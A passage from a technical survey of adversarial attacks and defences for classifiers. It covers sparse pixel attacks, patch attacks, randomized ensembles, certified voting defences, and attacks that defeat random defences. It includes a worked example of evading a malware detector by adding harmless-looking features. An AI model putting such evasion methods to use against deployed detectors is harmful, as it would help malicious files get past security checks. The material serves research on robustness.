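The mathematics suggests why training is unstable. Let θ stand for the network's weights, and suppose they change slightly from θ₁ to θ₂. The worst attack on an image may then jump from one set of pixels to a completely different one. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes before and after, the training gradient can jump by up to

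$$L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

however small the change in the weights is. The two constants describe how sensitive the network is. For faint changes to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, with the usual limit of 8/255, the total distance between two attacks is at most about 193. For changes to 120 pixels, it can be 720.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that large jumps happen. Zhong and colleagues also measured the difference between the training gradients from a one-step attack and a long one. The difference averaged 15.8 when the attack changed a single pixel, and was below 0.001 for the other kinds of attack they tried.

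### Smoothing the loss

The repair makes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, vary less abruptly. Zhong and colleagues combine three changes:

- They replace each label with a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. This soft label might give "cat" 80% and "dog" 15% instead of giving "cat" everything.
- They use TRADES, which balances performance on the unaltered image against performance on the attacked one.
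- They add random sparse noise to the training images, so that the network sees changes in places that the one-step attack would miss.

Soft labels seem to matter most. Mixing the loss on unaltered and attacked images raised the plain one-step network only from 0.0% to 2.6%. Adding soft labels to plain training raised it to 29.3%, and adding noise as well raised it to 43.8%. With TRADES and both additions, it reached 63.0%.

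The theory explains less of this than the experiments do. With Zhong and colleagues' weighting, mixing the two losses shrinks the formula's distance term by only a quarter, and soft labels don't affect the formula. A separate result shows that soft labels can limit how fast the loss itself changes, but doesn't quantify the effect. The smoother loss goes along with better training, but the proofs don't establish that it is the whole cause.

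The next table gives robust accuracy under the combined attacks, which change 20 pixels in CIFAR-10 images and ten in images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Training method | Attack steps | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 67.0% | 41.6% |
| TRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 70.9% | 50.2% |
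| TRADES, soft labels and noise | 20 | 82.2% | 65.5% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| TRADES, soft labels and noise | 1 | 82.5% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 52.2% |

Soft labels and noise also help plain 20-step training, raising its accuracy under attack from 41.6% to 52.8% on CIFAR-100. However, they lower accuracy on unaltered images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, they add 3.8 points under attack but lose 7.6 points on unaltered images. The main advantage of the one-step method is speed. It took 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, while 20-step training took more than five hours.

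The result also depends on the network. The same one-step method reached 78.6% on CIFAR-10 with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, but only 58.9% with a small Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. This gap is larger than the one between using one attack step and 20.

### Bits and words

Most of this evidence comes from colour images. A binary feature, such as those in a malware detector, can only flip, so an attacker just chooses which places to change. Choosing the wrong places caused one-step training to fail, so the failure should be at least as serious with binary features. Adversarial training can still help with discrete inputs, as it did in the event-camera experiments.

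The changes an attacker can make also differ between malware and images. An attacker can safely add keywords to a PDF file but not remove them, so training on unrestricted flips would largely use files that no attacker could produce. For text, the attacker has to choose both a position and a replacement word that preserves the meaning. Fooling a classifier with a word that changes the true topic would count as a success under only some definitions of an adversarial input. Because of these limits, a robust accuracy measured on pixels may not hold for words or file features.

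### Patches that fit inside the budget

Zhong and Liu also attacked their sparse-trained networks with small square patches, and robust accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that training against scattered pixels carries over poorly to other kinds of change. Two 3-by-3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every such attack is also allowed under a budget of 20 pixels. Any image that truly withstands every change within that budget must therefore withstand the patch attack too.

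| Network and data | Attack | Pixels changed, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Any pixels | 20 | 61.7% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Two 3-by-3 patches | 18 | 46.7% |
| Plain, ImageNet-100 | Any pixels | 200 | 61.2% |
| Plain, ImageNet-100 | Two 10-by-10 patches | 200 | 10.0% |

ImageNet-100 is a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. For both datasets, the networks in the two rows have the same accuracy on unaltered images and appear to be the same network. If so, at most 46.7% of CIFAR-10 images withstand every change to 20 pixels, and at most 10.0% of ImageNet-100 images withstand every change to 200. The general attacks could have used the same patches but did not find them. Even the gradient-guided search, at 58.0% on CIFAR-10, missed many adversarial inputs.

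Patches are probably easier to find because there are far fewer of them than sets of scattered pixels. A 3-by-3 patch has only 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and a pair of patches has about 400,000, compared with 5 × 10^41 sets of 20 pixels. Neighbouring pixels can also form an edge or a spot that a convolutional filter responds to, while scattered ones may not.

Experiments on traffic signs show a similar pattern. Zhong and Liu trained a network on German road signs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and it classified 85.4% of the test images correctly when attackers could change 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. Zhong and colleagues later repeated the test on 32 by 32 images with a budget of 12 pixels, also 1.2%. After the same kind of 20-step training, robust accuracy was 43.2%. They attribute the stronger attacks to the smaller search space, but the networks also differed. High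 robust accuracy on large images may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of searching them for successful attacks.

Training on patches raised robust accuracy against the two 3-by-3 patches from 46.7% to 72.3%, and against the two 10-by-10 patches from 10.0% to 35.8%. A developer could train on both patches and scattered pixels, but attackers could then try lines, rings or other shapes within the same pixel limit.

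### Do any of these tests exceed m + 1?

Shamir and colleagues expect sparse adversarial inputs to remain after adversarial training, so about m + 1 changes should still fool a hardened network. The CIFAR-100 results can't test this, because m + 1 is 101 with 100 classes, and changing ten pixels alters at most 30 colour values. An image that withstands a ten-pixel attack may still have an adversarial input 101 changes away.

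The other tests allow more than m + 1 changes. On CIFAR-10, the prediction is 11 changes and the budget is 20 pixels, or up to 60 colour values. On ImageNet-100, the prediction is 101 and the budget is 200 pixels. On the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, the prediction is 44 and the larger budget is 600 pixels. A budget of 20 pixels covers every possible change to 11 colour values, even if each value is in a different pixel. The attacks are also untargeted. If no change within the budget can alter an image's predicted class, a targeted attack with the same budget would fail too.

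On CIFAR-10, the sparse-trained network still classifies up to 46.7% of images correctly, while the ordinary network gets none right. Failed searches seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. In Zhong and Liu's tests at 20 pixels, random search left the ordinary network with no correct answers, but the sparse-trained one classified 61.8% of images correctly. Random search doesn't use the gradient, so a misleading gradient can't explain that gap. Sparse adversarial training therefore probably moves the boundary on a substantial share of images, as long as pixels stay within their normal range.

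Because of that last condition, the result doesn't refute the prediction, which allows pixel values of any size. A network might resist every permitted colour in 20 pixels and still fail if one of those pixels could be a thousand times brighter than white. The experiments don't test such values, which no image file could contain.

The surviving images also have no proof of robustness, and the patch results show how far a search for attacks can fall short. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies neural networks against few-pixel attackers by branch and bound, which divides the possible attacks into groups and rules out whole groups at once. Applying a method like this to the sparse-trained networks at 11 changed values could show whether training defeats the prediction within the normal range of pixel values. Testing the original claim would require the same proof with no limit on those values.

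## Does the protection come from randomness or from voting?

Defenders use randomness in two different ways. Some classifiers make a new random choice each time they run, such as which network to use or which pixels to hide, and return the resulting answer, so the same input can get different answers on different runs. A smoothed classifier makes thousands of such choices and returns the most common answer. Unless two classes are nearly tied, the vote gives the same result every time, so a smoothed classifier is almost a fixed function of its input.

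When a classifier makes a fresh random draw for each prediction, an attacker has to choose the altered input before the draw, and the attack succeeds with some probability. When the classifier takes a vote instead, the same altered input nearly always works or nearly always fails. Adversarial risk for a classifier that draws afresh is therefore the highest probability of error that any permitted change to an input can produce, averaged over all inputs.

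### One input and three classifiers

Suppose three classifiers all correctly classify an input x that starts with three zeros. The first is wrong whenever the first bit is 1, the second whenever the second bit is 1, and the third whenever the third bit is 1. Each has a different adversarial input one flip away from x.

| Flips allowed | Attacker's chance against a known classifier | Against a random pick | Against a majority vote |
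|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one flip, the attacker can fool any one of the three classifiers, but the other two outvote it. With two flips, the attacker can fool two classifiers and win the vote, so picking a classifier at random becomes the better defence.

A vote can be worse than each of its members. Suppose three classifiers vote, and an attacker can fool the first and second together on a third of the inputs, the second and third together on another third, and the first and third together on the rest. Each classifier then fails on two thirds of the inputs, and a random pick fails with probability two thirds, but the majority vote fails on all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a random pick never has a higher adversarial risk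 than its worst member. They note that this guarantee doesn't hold for ensembles that average their members' scores.

Voting has at most twice the adversarial risk of picking a member at random, though, because a vote goes wrong only when at least half of the members do. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (2023) uses a bound of this kind for two classes, and trains a random ensemble so that it can deploy the deterministic version.

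Ablation, which hides all but a few random pixels, shows the same contrast on a larger scale. On an MNIST digit with 45 visible pixels, changing eight pixels affects at most 38% of the possible copies. If the base classifier is right on 97% of the copies of the original, a single fresh copy of the attacked image still gets the right answer at least 59% of the time, and the full vote always does. With twelve changed pixels, the single copy is still right at least 46% of the time, but the vote has no guarantee. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) proves a general form of the single-copy guarantee, in which an attack can raise the error rate by no more than the largest amount that any permitted change can shift the probability of any set of answers. Randomness limits how much each change can shift the probabilities, and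 voting makes the answer certain when the right class has a large enough lead.

### When a random pick beats its members

Without an attacker, picking a classifier at random is no better than always using the best one. The random pick's ordinary error rate is the average of the individual classifiers' error rates, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) notes.

With an attacker, the random pick can beat that average. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for the difference. For each input, they compare the share of members that the attacker could fool separately with the largest share that a single altered input fools at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player tries to match the other's hidden coin. Then

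$$\text{risk of the random pick} = \text{average risk of the members} - \text{average gap}$$

For the three classifiers with one flip, the average risk is 1 and the gap is 2/3, which leaves a risk of 1/3. If the members' boundaries are parallel, the attacker can always find a single change that fools all the vulnerable members, so the gap is zero and mixing doesn't help. A random pick beats the best member only if the gap is larger than the difference between the average member's risk and the best member's.

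Dbouk and Shanbhag show that if the members' adversarial risks are η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, no choice of probabilities brings the risk of the random pick below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, …, η_M/M. If an attacker can always fool each of three members on its own, the risk of the random pick is therefore at least 1/3, which the example achieves. With two members, the best strategy is always either to pick each half of the time or to use one of them alone.

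Trained networks fall far short of these limits because a change that fools one network often fools another. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on CIFAR-10, with faint changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 48.7%. A random pick among four networks, each trained partly on attacks against the earlier ones, reached 52.1%. Averaging the scores of four networks trained by a different method gave almost exactly the same figure, so in this comparison the random pick was no more robust than averaging, though it used a quarter of the computation per image.

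### Replacing the draw with a threshold

For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a defender never strictly needs the draw. Let h(x) be the probability that a random classifier answers 1 on input x. Choose a threshold α and define a fixed classifier that answers 1 exactly when h(x) is above α. For at least one α, this fixed classifier has an adversarial risk no higher than that of the random one. The proof works as follows:

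1. Answering 1 with probability h(x) is equivalent to drawing α evenly between 0 and 1 and answering 1 if h(x) is above it. The random classifier is therefore a random pick among threshold classifiers.
2. If the true class is 0, the attacker wants to make h as large as possible. The altered input with the largest h is the best attack on every threshold at once. If the true class is 1, the same is true of the altered input with the smallest h.
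3. The attacker therefore loses nothing by not knowing α, and the risk of the random classifier is the average of the threshold classifiers' risks.
4. At least one threshold classifier is no worse than the average.

These steps work for any distance measure, so the result covers bit flips. In the example of three classifiers and one flip, suppose the true class is 1. Then h is 2/3 at each of the three harmful neighbours. Thresholds below 2/3 resist the attack and higher ones fail, so the average failure rate is again 1/3. Setting the threshold α to 1/2 gives the majority vote, or randomised smoothing if a base classifier sees noisy copies of the input instead.

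The best threshold may not be 1/2. In the example where each attack fools two classifiers together, h falls to 1/3 if the true class is 1, so only thresholds below 1/3 resist the attack. But a threshold that low makes it easier for an attacker to get class 0 inputs classified as class 1, so the defender has to balance the two kinds of error. Finding the best balance requires knowing the adversarial risk at each threshold, which is usually impossible to compute for a deep network.

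The fixed classifier may also lie outside the original family of models. For example, a majority vote of three linear classifiers is generally not linear, so a developer restricted to single linear classifiers may still gain from picking among them at random. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when the family is closed under unions and intersections. In such a family, for any two members, there is a member that answers 1 exactly where at least one of them does, and a member that answers 1 exactly where both do.

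Computing h is also an obstacle, because an ensemble of M networks has to run all M of them instead of one. For ablation, the defender can only estimate h from a sample of copies, which brings back a little randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs, and from their certificates, while keeping their performance.

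### When attacks cost the attacker something

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this result. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, also consider two classes and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture beats it. The mixture combines that classifier with a second one, chosen as the best response to the optimal attack on the first.

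The difference is that their attacker is penalised for each attack. In one version, the attacker's score is the error rate minus λ times the share of inputs altered, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the original classifier has a weight of 0.95 in the mixture. A change that fools only the second classifier succeeds 5% of the time, which is less than the penalty of 0.1, so the attacker leaves the input unchanged. A change that fools only the first now scores 0.85, compared with 0.9 against the original classifier alone. The theorem requires the original classifier's weight to be above both λ and 1 − λ. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and no mixture satisfies the condition, so the two theorems are compatible.

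Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of this kind for CIFAR-10, with a weight of 0.8 on an adversarially trained network and 0.2 on a network trained normally on attacked images. They reported a robust accuracy of 55%, against 42% for adversarial training alone. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool the second network on every image. If so, the mixture's robust accuracy is at most about 45%, and the reported figure is too high. An attacker can fool the first network on at least 58% of images, which fools the mixture with probability at least 0.8. On the other 42%, the attacker can fool the second network, which fools the mixture with probability at least 0.2. The risk is therefore at least 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42%, or about 55%. Stronger attacks, including the one in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), later broke the defence.

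Assuming that changes have a cost is more realistic when people alter their own data to get a loan or a university place. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies applicants who change their features only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In one example, a cluster of unqualified applicants lies between two groups of qualified ones, and the classifier is a single cut-off. The best fixed cut-off has an error rate of 61% once applicants respond to it. Picking at random between two cut-offs lowers this to 50%, because the unqualified applicants can satisfy only one of them and so get through half the time. On three real datasets, picking at random between two decision trees beat the best single tree when the cost of changing features was neither very low nor very high.

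Geary and Gouk also compare fresh draws with keeping one fixed classifier secret. The secret classifier can work better against applicants who act alone, but it loses its advantage once they pool a few observations. Fresh draws don't depend on secrecy, since applicants already know the probabilities and can't predict the next draw from earlier ones.

### More than two classes

The threshold argument fails with three or more classes, because the attacker no longer has a single probability to push up or down. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely inputs, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. Each pair of neighbours shares a point that the attacker can turn either input into. A fixed classifier has to pick one class at each shared point, so it can protect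 at most two of the five inputs, and its adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can choose between the two classes with equal probability at each shared point, which gives a risk of 1/2.

A similar example works with three bits and one flip. The inputs are 000, 110, 101 and 011, equally likely and each in its own class. Every string with an odd number of ones is one flip from exactly three of these inputs, as 100 is from 000, 110 and 101. Any two inputs share such a string, so a fixed classifier can protect only one input and has a risk of 3/4. A classifier that picks at random among the three possible classes is right with probability 1/3 after any flip, so its risk is 2/3. The protection here comes from the fresh draw, because a vote over many draws would give a three-way tie on every altered string, and any fixed rule for breaking the ties would bring the risk back to at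 least 3/4.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the advantage can be much larger. If every pair of K inputs shares an altered version but no three do, a fixed classifier protects one input in K, while a randomised one is right half the time. The difference approaches 1/2 as K grows.

But in these examples even the best random classifier is wrong at least half the time, because an attacker can make inputs of different classes identical. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2r changes apart, some fixed classifier withstands every attack of r changes, and randomness can't improve on it. Photographs probably come close to meeting this condition when the attacker can change only a few pixels. Random draws may still help a developer who can't find that classifier, but the benefit then depends on the trained networks rather than on the distance between classes.

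### What concentration implies for random classifiers

The theorem of Diochnos and colleagues assumes a fixed set of misclassified strings, which a random classifier doesn't have. Instead, each string x has a probability e(x) of a wrong answer. Call the average of these probabilities ε, and let S be the set of strings on which e(x) is at least ε/2. Strings in S contribute at most the share of S to the average, and the rest contribute at most ε/2, so

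$$\varepsilon \leq \text{share}(S) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

S therefore contains at least a fraction ε/2 of all strings, and concentration applies to it as it does to a set of errors. With 784 random bits and an average error of 1%, S contains at least 0.5% of all strings. About half of all strings are then within 36 flips of S, and 99% are within about 69. For a fixed classifier with the same error rate, the distances are 33 and 65 flips.

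The distances hardly change, but reaching S guarantees the attacker only a 0.5% chance of a wrong answer, whereas reaching an error of a fixed classifier guarantees a wrong answer. No version of the argument can guarantee a chance above ε, because a classifier might give a wrong answer with probability 1% on every string. Its average error is then 1%, and no change to the input makes an error any more likely.

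That classifier is safe only if one wrong answer in a hundred is acceptable. An attacker who can submit the same string repeatedly, with a fresh draw each time, will get a wrong answer after 100 attempts on average, without flipping any bits. Taking a vote over many draws removes these errors. For other random classifiers, the vote can be wrong only where e(x) is at least 1/2, which is true of at most a fraction 2ε of all strings. If there are no such strings, the vote is always right. But if they make up 1% of all strings, the original theorem applies, and half of all strings are within 33 flips of one where the vote is almost certain to be wrong.

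### A vote without randomness

A defender can also limit each coordinate's influence on a vote without using randomness during use. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes an early step in this direction, a spam filter that divided its features into random subsets and had one classifier for each. The filter switched between two classifiers at random to make its rules harder for spammers to work out. It was right 96.2% of the time on ordinary mail, compared with 98.4% for a single classifier that used all the features.

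Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, have the classifiers vote instead. They assign each input coordinate to exactly one of T submodels, so changing r coordinates can alter at most r votes. Each altered vote can reduce the winner's lead over a rival by two, so apart from ties the certified radius is half the lead, rounded down.

Suppose 115 submodels give 60 votes to the correct class, 33 to the runner-up and 22 to other classes. The lead of 27 votes certifies the prediction against 13 changes. If 13 votes move from the correct class to the runner-up, the correct class still wins by 47 to 46.

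The 22 votes for other classes don't help the correct class here. Hammoudeh and Lowd use them in a run-off between the two leading classes, in which every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 17 of those 22 submodels score the correct class higher, it wins the run-off by 77 to 38, and the attacker needs 20 changes to reverse the result. The certificate also has to rule out attacks that need fewer changes, such as keeping the correct class out of the run-off or getting a stronger opponent into it.

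The guarantee covers an attacker who gives the chosen coordinates any values, in the test input and in every training example, but does not change the training labels. A coordinate altered in both places counts once. This fits a sensor network in which an attacker has controlled a few sensors from the start. The method uses no sampling, so its guarantee holds with certainty, whereas ablation certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

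The next table compares the method with ablation, using the improved certificates of Jia and colleagues. A coordinate here is a whole pixel, which on CIFAR-10 includes all three colour values.

| Data | Method | Median certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Separate submodels | 13 | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate submodels, tuned for accuracy | 10 | 75.0% |
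| CIFAR-10 | Ablation | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | Separate submodels | 12 | 87.2% |
| MNIST | Separate submodels, tuned for accuracy | 10 | 96.1% |
| MNIST | Ablation | 10 | 93.1% |

Without the more elaborate run-off vote, the best medians are 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, so the method beats ablation on MNIST only with that vote.

The gain over ablation probably arises because each submodel always sees the same pixels and can specialise in them, while ablation needs one network that copes with every possible selection. The way the pixels are shared out doesn't explain the gain. With 115 submodels, each sees about nine of the 1,024 pixels, and 13 changed pixels can affect 13 votes, or 11.3%. If each ablated copy also showed nine pixels, 13 changes would affect slightly fewer votes, because some copies would contain more than one changed pixel. Giving each submodel pixels spread evenly across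 the image, instead of a random set, also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points.

The submodels took about ten times as long to train as the ablation network, but certifying an image took 7 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. With 180 submodels, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any change to 24 pixels, whether scattered or in patches. For comparison, Zhong and Liu's sparse-trained network withstands every change to 20 pixels on at most 46.7% of images.

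### Thirteen pixels against a prediction of eleven

For ten classes, the few-inputs argument predicts that m + 1 = 11 changes are enough. The CIFAR-10 certificate shows that at least half of the test images withstand any change to 13 pixels. Eleven colour values lie in at most eleven pixels, so the certificate covers them. The MNIST median of 12 is an even closer comparison, because each pixel has only one value and Shamir and colleagues changed 11 pixels of the same kind of image in their demonstration. The certificates hold however large the new pixel values are, because they assume that a submodel with an altered pixel may vote for any class. Since they cover every possible change to that many pixels, they provide evidence that failed attacks on hardened networks couldn't.

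Whether they refute the prediction depends on what counts as the network's scores. If the scores are the vote totals, the argument doesn't cover the ensemble, because the path-following attacker relies on scores that change gradually, while vote totals are whole numbers that stay constant and then jump. If the scores are the ten outputs of each submodel, the map from inputs to scores is piecewise linear, and the vote is a rule for choosing a label, which Shamir and colleagues allow to be arbitrary. But the CIFAR-10 ensemble then has 1,150 scores instead of ten, and an attacker would need about 1,151 changes to match all of them, so withstanding 13 changes doesn't contradict the prediction.

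However, a small modification makes the ensemble satisfy the premises again. Each submodel can give a class a full vote if the class leads its rivals by some small margin, no vote if it trails by that margin, and a fraction that rises linearly in between. ReLU units and max-pooling can compute these soft votes, and the totals are ten continuous, piecewise linear scores. Changing one pixel still affects only one submodel and reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the margin is small enough, every submodel casts its original votes on the unaltered test images, and the certificates without the run-off still hold. At least half of the CIFAR-10 images would therefore withstand any change to 11 pixels, the number that should have been enough to reach any class.

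So the m + 1 rule fails even for a piecewise linear classifier with ten scores that a developer could train. The rule assumes that the free coordinates can move the scores in every direction, which isn't true here. When every submodel is beyond its margin, small changes to the pixels don't affect any of the ten totals. A large change can overturn one submodel's vote but can't affect the others, however large it is. The rule may still hold for ordinary networks, in which a single pixel can influence every score without limit.

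## Do random defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Some defenders randomise each prediction, hoping that an attack prepared for one random draw will fail on the next. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resize each 299-by-299 photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels. They then place it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fill the rest with zeros. They use the existing network without retraining it.

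Carlini and Wagner's attack, in a version that keeps the Euclidean change small, made a standard network misclassify all 5,000 ImageNet photographs in the test. With random resizing and padding as a defence, the network correctly classified 96.9% of the altered photographs, compared with 97.3% of the unaltered ones. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence placed second among 107 teams in the 2017 contest that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes.

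But that attack did not account for the defence. It looks for the smallest change that works, so its images lie just across the decision boundary, and a slight shift can move them back. When Xie and colleagues designed images to fool the classifier at a fixed sample of sizes and positions together, accuracy fell to 32.8%. There are 12,528 possible combinations, and they called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible".

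### Attacking the average

An attacker doesn't have to deal with the combinations one by one. The standard method is to look for a change that raises the average loss over the random draws. If t is one random draw of the transformation and f is the network, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[\text{loss}(f(t(x)))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(f(t(x)))]$$

The left side is the direction the attacker wants, and the right side is an average that the attacker can estimate by running the network on a few random draws at each step.

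The total number of possible draws hardly matters. If a finished image fools the network on all 100 fresh draws the attacker tries, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works on at least 97% of all draws, whether there are 12,528 or 10^73. Defenders use the same reasoning when they estimate a smoothed classifier's vote from 10,000 copies.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method against several random defences. Their attacker knows the network, the defence and the probabilities of the draws, but not the draws themselves. Against random resizing and padding, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every attack also made the network output the wrong class that the attacker had chosen in advance. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times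 out of ten. An image that fools the network on 90% of draws would pass that test 35% of the time.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in each layer of the network, with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs, and scales up the rest. The original tests used a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and reduced accuracy to 9% with changes of up to 0.015 per pixel, and to 0% with changes of up to 0.031.

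Of two other defences, one deletes random pixels and fills them in again, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Their inventors measured accuracies above 60% and thought it crucial that the attacker not know the random draws. Averaging over the draws, and using smooth approximations for the steps that have no gradient, reduced the accuracy to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence merely hides the gradient, such as random search succeeding where a gradient attack fails. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences hide the gradient without showing the signs. When the attacker changes only a few pixels, the signs can also wrongly suggest that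 a defence merely hides the gradient. Random search did much better than most gradient attacks on the sparse-trained network described earlier, yet that network is probably much more robust than an ordinary one.

### Deleting features from a malware file

All of these attacks limited either the size of the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change, and none limited the number of pixels changed. But averaging doesn't depend on the distance measure or need a gradient.

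Suppose a malware detector raises an alarm if a file has more suspicious features than harmless-looking ones. Before every scan, it deletes each feature with probability one half. A malicious file has ten suspicious features, and its author can add harmless-looking ones but can't remove anything.

| Harmless features added | Chance of evading the plain detector | Chance of evading with random deletion |
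|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 59% |
| 15 | 100% | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The attacker doesn't need to know which features the detector will delete. Random deletion roughly doubles the number of additions needed for near-certain evasion. But five additions, which never fool the plain detector, are enough against random deletion if the attacker can resubmit the same file. The file gets through after about seven attempts on average.

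If the features have different weights, random deletion halves each feature's average effect on the score but doesn't change their ranking, so the attacker adds the same features in the same order. With a deep network, the attacker can estimate each candidate feature's average effect by running the detector on a sample of deletions. Using the same deletions for every candidate removes much of the noise from the comparison.

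### How much do random bits help?

With b random bits, a defender can choose among at most 2^b classifiers. Random resizing and padding has 12,528 versions, or 13.6 bits. An attacker who can classify 1,000 images a second could check an altered photograph against every version in 13 seconds. Keeping 45 of 784 pixels at random, as in ablation, takes about 245 bits. An attacker can't check that many versions but can still sample them.

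The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of protection. The random pick among three classifiers described earlier uses only 1.6 bits but defeats a one-flip attacker two times out of three, while random resizing uses 13.6 bits and failed completely against the averaging attack. Protection depends on the largest share of draws that any single permitted change can fool, and smoothing certificates limit that share.

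### When the average loss misleads the attacker

Averaging the loss can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The loss measures how close a network is to an error, but the attacker wants actual errors, and the change with the highest average loss may not cause any.

Suppose a defender picks one of two networks at random, and the correct class leads by 1 point in both. The attacker may flip one bit. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)).

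| Flip | Lead in network 1 | Lead in network 2 | Average loss | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Bit A | −0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Bit B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0% |

An attacker who maximises the average loss flips bit B, which fools neither network, so the defence appears perfect even though flipping bit A would have fooled it half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag analyse this problem for linear classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients. An attack that follows it is in effect attacking a classifier that may not be in the ensemble, so it can miss a harmful change even when one exists. If the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel out, and the attack stops moving. Some ensemble training methods are designed to make the gradients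 differ, which can raise measured robustness without raising true robustness.

Their own attack, called ARC, deals with the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that the defender picks most often.
2. Treat this network as linear near the current input, and find the direction of its nearest boundary.
3. Add enough of that direction to fool the network, then scale the whole change to stay within the budget.
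4. Keep the new change if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise, and go on to the next member.

For deep networks, the attack repeats these steps many times, moving a short distance each time. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the attack finds a permitted change that fools at least one member if such a change exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. The change it finds may not be the most damaging one.

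They tested the attack on two-network mixtures of the kind Pinot and colleagues had proposed, with the adversarially trained network as the first member.

| Data and permitted change | First network alone | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every pixel by up to 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length up to 128/255 | 62.4% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
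| CIFAR-100, every pixel by up to 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, every pixel by up to 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture seems much more robust than the first network alone under the average-loss attack, but under ARC it is less robust in every row. The defender was already picking the first network about 90% of the time, and the best choice against ARC was to always pick it.

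Adding a random start and ten restarts slightly weakened the average-loss attack, raising the measured accuracy in the first row from 61.1% to 63.0%. The two-bit example shows how this can happen, since a more thorough search for the highest average loss is more likely to end at bit B.

In another ensemble, each of the three members resisted about 87% of the attacks made for the other two, but none of those made for itself. The ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 43.4% against the average-loss attack to 14.9% against ARC, so a single change must often fool two or three members at once.

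Dbouk and Shanbhag tested only changes limited by Euclidean distance and faint changes to every pixel. ARC scales its changes to fit the budget, so it would need modifying for bit flips. One option is to rank flips by the share of ensemble members they fool and use the loss only to break ties.

### Keeping the draw secret

An averaging attacker needs to run the defence in private. A defender can try to prevent this by keeping the model on a server, or by making the random choice once and never revealing it. The attacker then has to learn about the classifier through queries, which the defender can count and limit.

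Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but doesn't know the training examples or the random bits used in training. After q queries with yes-or-no answers, the attacker must commit to a plan that specifies how to alter every input. The plan works if it causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. The argument is short:

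1. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans.
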